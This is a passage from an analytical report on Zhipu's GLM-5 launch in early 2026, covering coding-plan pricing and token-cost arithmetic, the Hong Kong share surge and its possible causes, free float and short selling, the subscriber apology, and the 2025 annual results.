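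When GLM-5 became available on the plan, it used up the allowance faster than GLM-4.7. jia.je records that from 14 February one GLM-5 prompt counted as three GLM-4.7 prompts. Two days later Zhipu reduced the rate to double, except from 14:00 to 18:00, when it stayed triple. In January, Wallstreetcn's *Demand is too hot!* (2026) had already reported slow responses and errors on weekday afternoons.

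### Why a flat fee can lose money on heavy users

A coding agent sends the growing conversation back to the model at every step. As *FlowPlan* (2026) describes, token use therefore grows with both the number of calls and the amount of earlier conversation that each call repeats.

An agent's total token use grows faster than its number of calls. If an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each step adds 1,500, the total over n calls is 20,000 × n + 1,500 × n(n − 1)/2. Twenty calls process 685,000 tokens, and a hundred calls process about 9.4 million, nearly fourteen times as many.

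Caching keeps this affordable. The server stores its work on the part of the conversation that has not changed, and reusing that work costs less than doing it again. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of four coding agents repairing bugs, found that such reused tokens made up 96% of the input in Claude Code. *Context Has a Price* (2026) gives a simple formula for the cost of a task:

cost = U + cC + pO

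Here U is the number of new input tokens, C the number of cached input tokens and O the number of output tokens. The weights c and p are the prices of a cached input token and an output token, each divided by the price of a new input token. For GLM-5, c is 0.2 and p is 3.2.

At GLM-5's API prices, a million tokens of agent work cost about $0.25, assuming 0.5% are output and 96% of the rest are cached. jia.je uses the same output share in a similar estimate for another coding plan. Roughly three-quarters of the cost is for rereading the cached conversation, and less than a tenth is for the model's output. Without a cache, the same million tokens would cost about $1.01.

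*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that input accounts for most of the cost of agentic coding, even with caching, and is generally harder to predict than output. A provider charging a flat fee therefore has trouble predicting the larger part of the cost of serving its users.

Some of the cost is also outside Zhipu's control. In a review of the research, *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) cites a 2.5-fold difference in the cost of a finished feature between harnesses, the programs that run an agent around a model, with the same model. Zhipu's subscribers chose their own harness. The same review notes that failed attempts cost more than successful ones because agents reread files and retry. Under a flat fee, the provider pays for those failures, which an API customer would otherwise pay for. Trimming the conversation does not reliably lower the cost. In one experiment, removing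 38.4% of the tokens returned by tools raised the bill by 6.8% because the agent spent extra turns recovering the lost information.

The model's size affects the cost partly through memory, because the total number of parameters determines how much the chips need. According to SemiAnalysis, each of GLM-5's expert layers contains 256 specialised sub-networks plus a shared one, and the model picks eight of the 256 for each token. All of them have to stay loaded because the next token may need a different eight. The published files are about twice the size of GLM-4.7's, according to Willison's *GLM-5*. At the same precision, a fixed stock of chips can hold only about half as many copies of the new model.

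Active parameters determine most of the computation, and GLM-5 has only 25% more of them than GLM-4.5. Sparse attention offsets part of the increase in long sessions, because GLM-5 attends in full to 2,048 selected earlier tokens however long the conversation is. GLM-5 was probably more expensive to serve than its predecessor, but these figures alone do not explain why Zhipu counted its use two or three times against the allowance.

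### A light and a heavy subscriber

Zhipu has not published what it costs to serve a subscriber, so the following example of the effect of a 30% price rise uses assumed figures.

Suppose two customers have the overseas Max plan, the first tier to get GLM-5. The plan costs $60 a month before the rise and $78 after it, close to the $80 Zhipu later charged. One customer uses 100 million tokens a month and the other 2 billion. Both have the mix of cached input, new input and output described above, which costs $0.25 per million tokens at API prices and costs Zhipu half that to serve.

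| Per month | Light subscriber | Heavy subscriber |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 100 million | 2 billion |
| Value at API prices | $25 | $500 |
| Assumed cost of serving | $12.50 | $250 |
| Fee less cost at $60 | +$47.50 | −$190 |
| Fee less cost at $78 | +$65.50 | −$172 |

The light subscriber would have spent less on the API, and in effect pays extra for not having to track usage. The heavy subscriber gets $500 worth of tokens for $60. At the old fee, Zhipu needs four light subscribers to cover the loss on each heavy one, so the plan breaks even when 20% of subscribers are heavy users. After the rise, it needs between two and three, and the plan breaks even at about 28%.

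A higher fee thus helps Zhipu mainly through its light users. It barely reduces the loss on the heavy subscriber, whose usage costs Zhipu $250 a month. A limit that cut this subscriber's usage by a third would save $83 a month, more than four times the $18 that the higher fee brings in. This may be why Zhipu changed the allowances in the same week as the prices.

The result depends on the assumed cost. If serving a token cost Zhipu the full API price, it would need almost thirteen light subscribers for each heavy one before the rise and eight after it. The rise lowers the required ratio under both assumptions, but a plan that is profitable at the lower assumed cost could lose money at the full API price. A higher price may also drive away light users first, as they get the least out of the plan, which would raise the average cost of serving those who remain.

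The assumed heavy user is not an extreme case. In *Plan Update Announcement*, Zhipu estimates that the full monthly allowance, after weekly limits, was worth about 15 to 30 times the fee at API prices. The estimate is for the plan as sold after February, so even on the stricter terms, $80 could buy $1,200 to $2,400 worth of tokens.

### The price next to Claude Code

Claude Code was the obvious comparison. Around that time, codingplan-3ev.pages.dev (2026) listed Anthropic's Pro plan at $20 a month, or $17 with annual payment, and its two Max plans at $100 and $200.

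| Monthly price, early 2026 | Entry | Middle | Top |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM Coding Plan after the rise | $10 | $30 | $80 |
| Claude | $20 | $100 | $200 |

Before the increase, a new customer's first month on Zhipu's entry plan cost about a seventh of Claude's price; afterwards, the plan cost half. The gap after the increase was wider in China, where Lite cost 49 yuan, compared with gfish-home's figure of roughly 145 yuan for a Claude Pro subscription.

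Zhipu's plans were cheaper than Anthropic's and also promised more usage. Zhipu advertised Lite as three times the usage of Claude Pro, its own Pro plan as five times Lite, and Max as four times its Pro plan. Max therefore offered 60 times the usage of Claude Pro, while Anthropic's $200 plan offered 20 times. But GLM-5 used up the allowance three times as fast during peak afternoon hours, which reduced Max to 20 times the usage of Claude Pro. A Max subscriber using GLM-5 at those hours got about the same advertised usage as on Anthropic's $200 plan, for 40% of the price.

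These multiples are marketing figures and deserve some suspicion. jia.je notes that Zhipu still described Lite as three times Claude Pro after cutting Lite's allowance from 120 prompts to 80. A lower price per prompt also may not save money if the model needs more attempts. GLM-5 was still behind Anthropic's best models on difficult coding work in February, so Zhipu needed some discount to win customers. It could raise its price and remain the cheaper choice, but by less than the headline prices imply.

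### Pricing power or scarce chips

Zhipu may have raised the price because it had become good enough to charge more, or because it had too few chips for its customers and wanted another way to hold back new ones. The Hugging Face article *GLM-5* gives the first explanation, saying that the company raised the price "to capitalize on demand".

The wider market gives the first reading some support. According to TrendForce, Zhipu, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and StepFun had all raised some API prices in 2025, after years in which Chinese AI companies used low prices and subsidies to win market share. The new tiers also suggest that Zhipu was trying to earn more from each customer. In China, Pro still offered five times Lite's allowance but now cost about three times as much instead of five, which gave Lite customers a good reason to upgrade.

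The evidence for scarcity is stronger. Within a few days Zhipu restricted GLM-5 to its most expensive tier, reduced the five-hour allowance and added a weekly one, while still limiting daily sales. A company that simply had a more desirable product would want to sell as much of it as possible. The afternoon surcharge is especially strong evidence because a token takes the same amount of calculation at any hour, so a higher rate at the busiest time reflects limited chip capacity rather than the cost of the work.

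The exemption for existing subscribers is harder to explain. They were already using the chips, and Zhipu neither charged them more nor asked them to use less. The price rise therefore could not bring in much revenue at first or relieve the existing load, but it could slow the arrival of new users and give existing ones a reason not to cancel.

The readings overlap, since a seller with more customers than it can serve has pricing power while the shortage lasts. But they imply different outcomes once more chips arrive.

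If customers were paying for the model's quality, sales should keep growing at the new price after Zhipu lifts the daily quota, and subscribers should renew without a discount. The gross margin of the cloud business should improve, because each token brings in more revenue but costs about the same to serve. Prices should hold when capacity grows, and perhaps even when a competitor releases a similar model for less.

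If Zhipu was rationing, sales should follow the supply of chips, and quotas should sell out only when they are small. Margins could still improve, but mostly through tighter limits on heavy users, and the cost of renting extra computing power might absorb much of the gain. Once the shortage eased, Zhipu would have to lower its prices or offer larger allowances to keep its machines busy.

Another increase soon afterwards, like Zhipu's in April, fits both readings as long as chips remain scarce. A better test is whether Zhipu keeps the February price and allowances once anyone who wants a subscription can buy one.

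## How investors and analysts explained the February rise

On Friday of that week, Bloomberg listed most of the explanations then circulating. GLM-5 had just taken first place among open-weight models, and Zhipu had raised the price of a subscription that customers were still queuing for. The company was preparing to list in Shanghai, and Chinese developers were rushing to release models before the Lunar New Year. Private investors were keen to own shares in one of the first AI developers they could invest in, and thin trading may have exaggerated the rise.

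All of these factors were real, but some had been present since January and others became public only after the shares had gained more than 50%, so they can't all explain the same part of the rise.

### JPMorgan's case and its HK$400 target

JPMorgan made the most detailed argument for buying. On Monday 9 February, a team led by Olivia Xu began covering Zhipu and MiniMax and rated both "overweight", meaning it expected the shares to beat their peers. The team set a year-end price target of HK$400 for Zhipu, almost twice the previous Friday's close.

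Wallstreetcn's *China's AI War* (2026) summarises the reasoning. Rising costs had cut the number of capable, well-funded model developers in China from over 200 to fewer than ten. Zhipu's on-premise business served regulated customers, such as government bodies and financial companies, that would find switching expensive and might pay again for each new model. The cloud business would also grow as programmers around the world took up GLM-4.7. JPMorgan expected revenue to grow by 127% a year until 2030, with a profit by 2029 and a net margin of 20% in 2030.

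Wallstreetcn applies that growth rate from 2026, which would multiply revenue about 27 times by 2030. Stock News' *JPMorgan Champions AI Leaders* applies it from 2025, which would multiply revenue about 60 times by the same year.

Despite its favorable price target for Zhipu, JPMorgan expected most of the lasting profit from generative AI in China to go to Tencent and Alibaba, because they control the apps through which people would use it. Tencent, for example, can put a chatbot inside WeChat, which has about 1.4 billion monthly users. An independent developer can offer neutrality, since a large company may prefer a supplier that doesn't compete with it.

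JPMorgan also expected Zhipu to need about RMB5 billion of outside funding in each of 2026 and 2027. The January offering, including the over-allotment, had raised about HK$4.8 billion after costs, or RMB4.3 billion at RMB0.89 to the Hong Kong dollar. The bank forecast that inference would grow from 7% of Zhipu's computing costs in 2025 to 68% in 2030. Training counts as research spending, but inference is a direct cost of sales, so Zhipu's gross margin would depend increasingly on what it could charge per token.

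The press covered the report on Tuesday, and Stock News credited it with a rise of as much as 24% during trading, slightly above the peak other outlets gave. A first recommendation from a large American bank could plausibly cause such a rise. It explains Monday's 36% rise less well, unless clients who received the report on Monday traded on it immediately.

JPMorgan's report also can't explain Friday's rise. The shares had already closed above the bank's year-end target on Thursday, at HK$402, and on Friday they closed about 21% above it. Anyone buying at that price had to be more optimistic than JPMorgan. GLM-5 could have been a reason for that optimism, because the bank had based its cloud forecast on the older GLM-4.7.

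### What a better model was worth

GLM-5 took its first place on Artificial Analysis from a model that Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, had released only weeks earlier. LMArena's Text Arena ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers, and the Hugging Face article *GLM-5* reports that GLM-5 also came first there among open models and eleventh overall.

This explanation is still possible even though half of the surge came before the launch. *Zhipu's stock price skyrocketed, creating another wave of multi-millionaires in Haidian*, an article on the investment news site 投资界, attributes much of the early gain to Pony Alpha, which reached the top of OpenRouter's popularity ranking within 24 hours. The name seemed to allude to the coming Year of the Horse, which pointed to a Chinese developer. On this account, buyers on Monday and Tuesday were betting on a model they could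 already try.

This explanation fits the timing best, because Monday was the first trading day after Pony Alpha appeared, but it doesn't easily account for the size of the rise. Moonshot's lead had lasted a few weeks, and there was little reason to expect Zhipu's to last much longer. Such a short lead is weak grounds for doubling the value of a company that might not make a profit until 2029. A buyer could reasonably argue that the ranking mattered less than what it implied about Zhipu's next models, but that can't be tested with a week of share prices.

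### What a 30% price rise could add

According to Wallstreetcn, an AI professional in Shanghai told Shanghai Securities News that Zhipu's decision to charge much more showed how far Chinese models had improved. The argument goes that if customers accepted the new price, Zhipu would earn more from subscriptions and would also show that a Chinese developer could escape the industry's long price war, just as JPMorgan was predicting that inference would become its main computing cost.

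The extra income from the price rise was tiny compared with the increase in the value of the shares. AASTOCKS's *HSI Ends Down 233 Pts; BUD APAC Tumbles 5%+* gives Thursday's gain as HK$89.60 a share. Across 445.8 million shares, that is HK$39.9 billion, or about RMB35.5 billion. The table compares this with the revenue that a 30% price rise could add in a year, under three assumptions about how much of Zhipu's business the price rise covered.

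| 30% rise applied to | Annual recurring revenue | Extra revenue a year | Value added on 12 February, divided by extra revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding subscription, January | RMB100m | RMB30m | about 1,180 |
| Whole cloud platform, January | RMB500m | RMB150m | about 240 |
| API business, March | RMB1,700m | RMB510m | about 70 |

Every row assumes that all customers paid 30% more and none left. The top row is closest to what Zhipu did, but it still overstates the extra revenue because existing subscribers kept their old price. The bottom row uses a figure from the investment bank China International Capital Corporation (CICC), which nobody had in February. AASTOCKS reported it on 1 April, after weeks of rapid growth. Even with that figure and no costs, the extra revenue would take about 70 years to equal one day's gain in market value.

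The price rise can therefore explain Thursday's gain only if investors took it as a sign that Zhipu's business would become much larger. How much larger depends on what they were willing to pay for a given amount of sales.

### The price-to-sales ratio

In February, investors had Zhipu's accounts for 2024 and for the first half of 2025. Subtracting revenue for the first half of 2024 from the 2024 total and adding revenue for the first half of 2025 gives about RMB459 million for the twelve months to June 2025.

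| | 6 February | 12 February | 13 February |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market capitalisation, HK$ billion | 91 | 179 | 216 |
| Market capitalisation, RMB billion | 81 | 160 | 192 |
| Ratio to 2024 revenue (RMB312m) | about 260 | about 510 | about 615 |
| Ratio to revenue in the year to June 2025 | about 175 | about 350 | about 420 |

At the January offer price, Zhipu's market value was about 150 times its 2024 revenue. That multiple roughly quadrupled in five weeks, during which the company published no new financial results.

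Past sales make a company growing this fast look expensive, so analysts used forecasts instead. Stock News' *CICC Initiates Coverage on MINIMAX-WP with "Outperform" Rating and HK$1109 Target Price* reports that on 20 February CICC valued MiniMax at 75 times its expected 2027 sales. For Zhipu's value at Friday's close to be the same multiple, its 2027 sales would have to reach about RMB2.6 billion, between five and six times its sales in the year to June 2025. Zhipu's sales would have passed that level if JPMorgan's growth rate had applied from the start.

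Thursday's gain looks less strange by the same measure. At 75 times sales, a RMB35.5 billion rise in market value corresponds to about RMB470 million of extra revenue in 2027, and the launch and the price rise together might well have raised someone's forecast by that much. At ten times sales, the same gain would require an extra RMB3.6 billion, more than eleven times Zhipu's revenue in 2024.

Only investors who expected both the growth and the multiple to last could defend the February price, and the boom had produced that multiple. JPMorgan set a price target of HK$700 for MiniMax on 9 February, and CICC set one of HK$1,109 eleven days later. CICC was also advising Zhipu on its Shanghai listing, so it had an interest in high valuations for AI developers.

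### Shanghai and the holiday releases

The case for the Shanghai listing rests on Zhipu's need for money. Mainland investors tended to pay more than Hong Kong investors for similar shares. According to Trivium China's *China's stock markets ease funding rules for tech startups* (2026), the three mainland exchanges announced on 9 February that unprofitable technology companies could raise further funds six months after listing. A company that needed RMB5 billion a year could therefore raise money there more than once.

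Zhipu filed its document for the Shanghai listing on Wednesday 11 February, and by that day's close the shares had already gained 54%. Zhipu had first registered for a mainland listing in April 2025, so the plan was not entirely new. Selling new shares in Shanghai would also reduce existing holders' percentage stake in the company. The filing may have helped the shares on Thursday and Friday, though Bloomberg said only that it "may have" lifted sentiment.

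The enthusiasm before the holiday had a precedent a year earlier, when a DeepSeek release set off worldwide excitement about Chinese AI. Bloomberg reported that investors were preparing for another one. JPMorgan, in a second note dated 11 February and cited by Wallstreetcn, described the most intense wave of flagship releases in the history of the Chinese internet and AI industry. ByteDance had a new video model, Alibaba was reportedly about to launch Qwen 3.5 with a 3 billion yuan promotion, and DeepSeek was said to be aiming to release a model called V4 in mid-February. AASTOCKS also cited Premier Li Qiang's call for more AI innovation and wider use of the technology as a reason for Thursday's gains.

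This helps explain why several AI shares rose in the same week, but investors were selective. On Thursday the Hang Seng Tech Index fell 1.7%. SenseTime, an older Chinese AI company, rose 6.8%, but Alibaba fell 0.9% even though it had a new model coming.

The expected release of DeepSeek V4 was also an odd reason to buy Zhipu shares. DeepSeek was reportedly concentrating on coding and very long prompts, so V4 threatened the GLM Coding Plan, whose price Zhipu had just raised. Anyone who bought Zhipu in anticipation of V4 was betting that excitement about the release would lift the shares more than the new competition would hurt them.

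### Few companies to buy

*90-sec tech check*, a January note from the Swiss asset manager Pictet (Chanavat, Zhu and Schwyn, 2026), described Zhipu and MiniMax as the world's first listed large language model developers. OpenAI and Anthropic were still private, so investors had few alternatives.

Zhipu's offering had also left many would-be buyers without shares. Its allotment results, published on 7 January, show that 50,907 of the 204,871 valid applications from the Hong Kong public succeeded, and most of those received only 100 shares.

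Vey-Sern Ling, a managing director at the Swiss bank Union Bancaire Privée, agreed that private investors were drawn to the two companies because they were among the first of their kind to list. He was also the clearest sceptic that week, telling Bloomberg that both were at an early stage, with "significant uncertainty" about how many customers would use their models and whether the companies could make money from them.

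After the surge, Bloomberg's *MiniMax shares surge 25% in HK* (2026) reported growing confidence in Chinese AI start-ups on Monday 16 February, although Zhipu gained only 4.7% that day. Cha's *Chinese AI start-ups surge after holiday in rotation from Big Tech* described investors moving out of large technology companies and into Zhipu and MiniMax when the market reopened after the holiday on 20 February.

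Scarcity better explains why a share price is high than why it suddenly rises. Listed AI developers were just as scarce in the first week of February, when Zhipu's shares fell by about 18%.

### How many shares could trade

Few of Zhipu's own shares could be traded, which added to the scarcity. The allotment results and the over-allotment filing from Knowledge Atlas Technology together give the free float.

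| | Shares |
|---|---|
| Sold in the offering, including the over-allotment | 43,032,400 |
| Held by cornerstone investors, locked until 7 July 2026 | 25,681,600 |
| Free float | 17,350,800 |
| Free float as a share of all 445,843,090 | 3.9% |

Caixin's *智谱基石解禁首日涨13% 近七成解禁股份对应投资者表态长期持有* (2026) implies a lower figure of about 11.7 million tradable shares before the cornerstone lock-up ended in July. It reported that the release of 25.68 million shares had raised the number of tradable shares to 3.2 times its previous level. That multiple is correct for the original offering but leaves out the 5.6 million over-allotment shares. With them, the multiple is about 2.5.

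The float was 17.35 million shares during the week of the surge, but it is less certain whether it was already that size before Monday, 9 February. That depends on which buyers had agreed to wait for the over-allotment shares. If they were ordinary investors, the float grew by almost half that Monday, the day of the week's largest gain. If they were cornerstone investors, the late shares went straight into lock-up and the float did not change.

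These shares rose in value from about HK$3.5 billion on 6 February to HK$8.4 billion a week later, while Zhipu's market capitalisation rose by HK$126 billion. 投资界 calculated that 424 employees now held an average of more than HK$14 million each in shares, but the partnership that held the shares could not sell them until January 2027.

Bloomberg's reference to thin trading is only partly right. Turnover in Zhipu's shares on Thursday was HK$2.65 billion, according to AASTOCKS. That was about 1% of the Hong Kong market's total for the day and 1.5% of Zhipu's market capitalisation, but 38% of the value of its free float. Some shares will have changed hands more than once, but trading was very heavy relative to the number available.

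A small float magnifies price moves. Suppose investors want to buy HK$350 million of Zhipu's shares at the price on 6 February, and the owners of another 5% of the tradable shares will sell for each 10% rise in the price. The order equals about 10% of the free float, so the price has to rise by about 20% to fill it, which adds about HK$18 billion to the market capitalisation. If all 446 million shares could trade, the same order would be for less than 0.4% of them, and the price would rise by less than 1%.

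By the same arithmetic, if the owners of HK$350 million of shares want to sell and buyers are equally hard to find, the price falls by about 20%. On 25 February, for example, Zhipu's shares fell 10.7%, according to Wallstreetcn's *The Hang Seng Index closed up 0.66%* (2026). Zhipu had warned investors the day before its listing that even small trades could move the price sharply because so few holders owned most of the shares.

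A small float does not determine whether a price rises or falls. Investors still needed a reason to buy, and they had plenty in the week of 9 February. The float also does not explain why Zhipu gained so much more than MiniMax, since Yu and Vishnoi's *China's hot, unprofitable AI stocks are hard to short until July* described a shortage of tradable shares at both companies in May.

### Who could sell short, and who could buy

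Investors who think a share is overpriced can sell it short, which means borrowing shares, selling them, and hoping to buy them back later at a lower price. Without short selling, sceptics who own no shares can only stay away, and the price mostly reflects the views of optimists.

There was probably little or no short selling of Zhipu that week. Hong Kong allows short selling only in shares on an official list. The exchange operator, HKEX, added 51 companies to the list from 13 February. Zhitong Finance's *The adjustment to the short-selling pool takes effect today* names nine of them, but not Zhipu. On 12 February AASTOCKS reported the day's short sales for almost every other share in its report, including SenseTime, Tencent and Alibaba, but not for Zhipu. On 1 April it reported HK$418 million of short sales in Zhipu, or 12.3% of turnover in the shares.

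Share-lending records suggest when this changed. According to EquiLend's *Market Flash on 2513 HK* (2026), investors had borrowed only 0.3% of the Zhipu shares available for lending on 24 February. Three trading days later they had borrowed 70%. The sudden jump looks like the result of a restriction being lifted, although short sellers may simply have decided to act after another large rise in the share price. Short selling was still expensive, because borrowing the shares cost about 30% a year. By late May the lending pool held 3.2 million shares, less than a fifth of the free float.

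In February, Zhipu was also not yet covered by Hong Kong's volatility control mechanism, which restricts trading in a share for five minutes after an unusually fast move. HKEX's *Detailed Changes to List of VCM Securities* (2026) shows that Zhipu joined the list on 8 June, with a threshold of 10%.

Mainland investors can trade Hong Kong shares through the Stock Connect link only if the shares are on an approved list, which most companies join through a periodic index review. Zhipu had been trading for only five weeks and had probably not yet joined the list, so Stock Connect is unlikely to have contributed to the surge.

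Zhipu's shares could clearly jump without mainland money. On 20 February, with mainland markets still closed for the holiday, they rose 42.7% while Tencent fell 2.1% and Alibaba 4.9%, according to Interactive Brokers' *Hong Kong Slides On Lack of Mainland Buyers* (2026). Wu's *Hong Kong's Hang Seng Tech Index welcomes MiniMax, Zhipu in AI milestone* reports that Zhipu joined the index only months later, so funds that track the index had no need to buy the shares in February either.

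### Why the causes cannot be separated

Economists often measure the effect of news on a share with an event study. They estimate what the share would have returned on an ordinary day and subtract that from what it did return. The difference is called the abnormal return:

abnormal return = R − (α + βM)

Here R is the share's return on the day and M is the market's. α is the share's usual daily drift and β is its usual sensitivity to the market, both estimated from its past prices. If α is zero and β is one, Zhipu's abnormal return on Thursday 12 February was 28.7% minus −1.7%, or 30.4 percentage points.

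The cause of those 30 points is hard to identify. Zhipu filed its listing document on Wednesday, released GLM-5 around that night and announced the price rise on Thursday morning. Thursday's return includes the effects of all three, plus those of Premier Li's remarks and the general excitement about AI shares. An event study of that one return can measure only their combined effect.

When pieces of news arrive at different hours, prices within the day can sometimes show which one moved a share price, but all three announcements were probably public before the market opened. The shares were up only 15% in mid-morning and climbed to a 42% gain in the afternoon, before losing part of it. If investors had only been reacting to the announcements, most of the rise should have come at the opening. The long climb suggests that many were buying because the price was already rising.

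The method also requires a longer price history than Zhipu had. Researchers commonly estimate α and β from a hundred or more trading days, but by 6 February Zhipu had been listed for only 22, and its shares had ranged from HK$116 to at least HK$262. Because the price was so volatile on ordinary days, even a 30% move is hard to attribute to news with much confidence. The 42.7% gain on 20 February was larger than any in the launch week, and Cha attributed it to money moving between groups of shares. The clues about Pony Alpha had also probably moved part of GLM-5's effect to Monday, so a study of the launch date would miss that part.

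MiniMax offers a rough comparison, because it also released a coding model on Thursday but had neither Zhipu's price rise nor its listing filing. When Wallstreetcn reported that afternoon, Zhipu's shares were up about 40% and MiniMax's between 21% and 25%. On a simple reading, a new model and the mood of the market explain a little over half of Zhipu's gain by then, and the price rise, the filing and any advantage GLM-5 had over MiniMax's model explain the rest. But if investors took Zhipu's price rise as good news for every Chinese developer, it lifted MiniMax's shares too, and the comparison understates the effect of the price rise.

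## Late February to April 2026: complaints, annual results and a second price rise

Zhipu's shares moved even more sharply after the launch week than during it. According to PortfoliosLab, a site that tracks investment returns, their best day between the listing and June was Friday 20 February, when they gained 42.7%. Their worst was the next trading day, Monday 23 February, when they lost 22.8%. Over the weekend in between, Zhipu apologised to its subscribers for the way it had introduced GLM-5.

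| Date | Price (HK$) | Change on the day | News at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 February | about 508 at the close | +4.7% | Zhipu appeals for computing power |
| 20 February | 725 at the close | +42.7% | Market reopens after the holiday |
| 23 February | 560 at the close | −22.8% | First session after the apology |
| 24 February | 674.50 at 11:37 | +20.4% | Anthropic accuses three of Zhipu's competitors |
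| 10 March | 691.50 at 14:04 | +20.3% | Zhipu launches an agent, AutoClaw |
| 12 March | 555.50 at the close | −8.9% | – |
| 18 March | 748.50 at 14:42 | +20.4% | Alibaba and Baidu announce price rises |
| After the 31 March results | – | up to +35% | Annual results |
| 8 April | – | up to nearly +19% | GLM-5.1 and higher API prices |

The closing prices for 16 and 23 February come from later quotes and their percentage changes.

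### The jump after the holiday

The Hong Kong stock market traded for half a day on 16 February and then closed until the 20th. Bloomberg reported that Zhipu's shares rose as much as 11% in the short session but kept less than half of that gain.

When trading resumed on Friday, investors switched from large technology companies to AI developers, as Cha described. The Hang Seng Tech Index fell 2.91% and Baidu more than 6%, according to Wallstreetcn, while MiniMax rose more than 14% and the newly listed Haizhi 28%. Investors had a reason to sell the large companies because regulators had summoned Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and JD.com the week before and told them to rein in their promotions.

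The switch explains why Zhipu rose but not why it rose three times as much as MiniMax, which Morgan Stanley, Jefferies and UBS had just recommended. Cha reported during the session that Zhipu had gained no more than 25%. The shares kept climbing and closed at their high for the day. As on 12 February, many investors seem to have bought because the price was already rising.

Bad news about the service did not put investors off. On 16 February, four days before the jump, CnTechPost's *Zhipu launches global 'computing power partner' recruitment to address surging GLM-5 demand* (2026) reported that more people were using GLM-5 at once than Zhipu's machines could handle, and that users faced queues, delays and stuttering. Zhipu had added Chinese-made chips several times and was still limiting sales of the coding plan, but it did not have enough computing capacity to meet demand. It was asking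 outside computing providers to help.

### What subscribers complained about

Slow service was only part of the problem. Hsiao's *Z.ai apology over GLM-5 rollout highlights operational risks for AI firms* describes a backlash over billing, throttling and the way existing customers could upgrade. It dates the apology to Saturday 21 February, and Zhong's *Zhipu apologises for three GLM 5 missteps unveils compensation plan* dates it to Sunday, but the market was closed on both days.

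According to Zhong, Zhipu admitted that its rules had not been transparent enough, that it had opened GLM-5 to users too slowly, and that it had designed the upgrade process for existing subscribers badly. Zhipu's rule changes within a week of the price rise are consistent with the first admission. It introduced weekly limits, raised them two days later, and changed the rate at which GLM-5 used up the allowance.

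The second concerned customers who had paid for a plan and could not use the new model on it. Zhipu blamed traffic that had grown faster than its capacity, and set out who could now use GLM-5:

- Max subscribers had full access.
- Pro subscribers had access but could face limits at peak hours.
- Lite subscribers would get it gradually, at off-peak hours, after the holiday.

Affected Lite and Pro subscribers could request refunds. Zhipu promised to start accepting requests within a week after the Chinese New Year, and subscribers had until 6 March to cancel through their account page. Zhong's report mentions no refunds for Max subscribers, who already had the model.

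The upgrade problem shows a weakness in February's exemption for existing subscribers. The exemption preserved their old price and allowance but did not guarantee access to Zhipu's best model, which went to a more expensive tier shortly after those on Lite and some on Pro had subscribed.

### Whether the apology caused the fall

Zhipu's shares fell HK$165 on Monday 23 February, although Zhong notes that the Hong Kong market rallied that day. In *Chinese AI Startups MiniMax, DeepSeek, Moonshot Face Distillation Accusations*, Lv and Zhang cite unnamed analysts who blamed Zhipu. The analysts thought the company had turned investors against it by launching a product and pursuing sales before it was ready to run the service.

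The timing supports them, since Monday was the first chance to trade on the apology. The refunds could not have mattered much. Refunding a full year of Pro, about RMB1,430 at the Chinese price, to all 242,000 paying developers Zhipu later reported would have cost about RMB346 million. The fall in the share price took about RMB65 billion off Zhipu's market capitalisation.

Investors may have worried more about lost customers or a longer shortage, though the shortage itself was already known. Lv and Zhang date both Zhipu's apology and its appeal for computing power to 21 February, but CnTechPost had reported the appeal before the holiday, and investors had responded by pushing the shares up 42.7%.

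MiniMax, which had issued no apology, also fell more than 13% on Monday. Over Friday and Monday together, MiniMax was roughly flat, while Zhipu rose about 10%. Part of Monday's fall therefore reversed Friday's gains in both stocks. The apology may partly explain why Zhipu fell 23% when MiniMax fell 13%, but Zhipu had also risen much more on Friday and had larger gains to lose.

On Tuesday morning Zhipu's shares recovered more than half of Monday's loss, and ET Net quoted them at HK$674.50 shortly before noon. Anthropic had just accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI of distillation, or training a model on the outputs of another company's model. Not being accused might have helped Zhipu's shares, but investors can't have taken the accusation very seriously, because MiniMax rose 5.5% the same morning.

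### March: OpenClaw and more swings

By Friday 6 March the shares had fallen to HK$532, according to Stock Analysis' *Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company Limited (HKG:2513)*. They next rose sharply on Tuesday 10 March, when Zhipu launched AutoClaw, its version of OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that had become extremely popular in China. Such agents use a great many tokens. China Daily's *Tencent, Zhipu shares jump on AI agents tapping into OpenClaw* (2026) put Zhipu's gain at 13%, down from the 20% ET Net had quoted earlier in the afternoon. Tencent rose 7.3%, its best day in a year, after launching a compatible agent called WorkBuddy.

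The gain lasted two days. Google Finance's *Knowledge Atlas Technology JSC Ltd* shows a close of HK$555.50 on 12 March, down from HK$609.50 the day before and below the price of about HK$575 before the AutoClaw launch. The shares were still about 15% above their close on 13 February, at the end of GLM-5's launch week.

On the afternoon of Wednesday 18 March the shares were again up about 20%. Cheng (2026) reported in *China's cloud giants cite exploding AI demand as prices hiked* that Alibaba and Baidu announced higher prices for AI computing that day. Investors may have concluded that Zhipu could charge more too, though only the date links the two events. This jump did not last either. GMT Eight's *Hong Kong AI New Narrative* (2026) put the shares at HK$627 at midday on 24 March, up 6.27%, so they had closed at about HK$590 the day before, lower than before the jump.

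### The annual results

Zhipu published its first annual results as a listed company on 31 March. Revenue for 2025 was RMB724.3 million, 131.9% more than in 2024, and the net loss was RMB4.72 billion. China Daily (2026) reports that both were worse than analysts' average estimates of RMB756 million in revenue and a loss of RMB3.76 billion. The shares nevertheless rose by as much as 35%. Wallstreetcn put this down to investors' interest in Zhipu's future income rather than its current losses.

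The accounts give a better picture of the cloud business than investors had in February. The second-half 2025 figures below are Knowledge Atlas Technology's full-year figures minus its first-half figures.

| Cloud business, RMB million | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | Full year 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 29.1 | 161.3 | 190.4 |
| Gross profit | −0.1 | 36.1 | 36.0 |
| Gross margin | −0.4% | about 22% | 18.9% |

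In the second half of 2025, when Zhipu introduced the coding plan, the cloud business went from roughly breaking even on its direct costs to keeping more than a fifth of its revenue after paying them. Zhipu credited more efficient inference, economies of scale and price increases. The accounts end on 31 December, six weeks before the February price rise, so they reflect only earlier increases. The first accounts to cover the February rise are Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026*.

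The improvement came while Zhipu was selling Lite at introductory prices of about $3 a month. This is some evidence that the cheap plan was not ruinous, perhaps because many subscribers used only a small part of their allowance. But the accounts do not separate subscriptions from API sales, so a good margin on the API could hide a loss on the plan.

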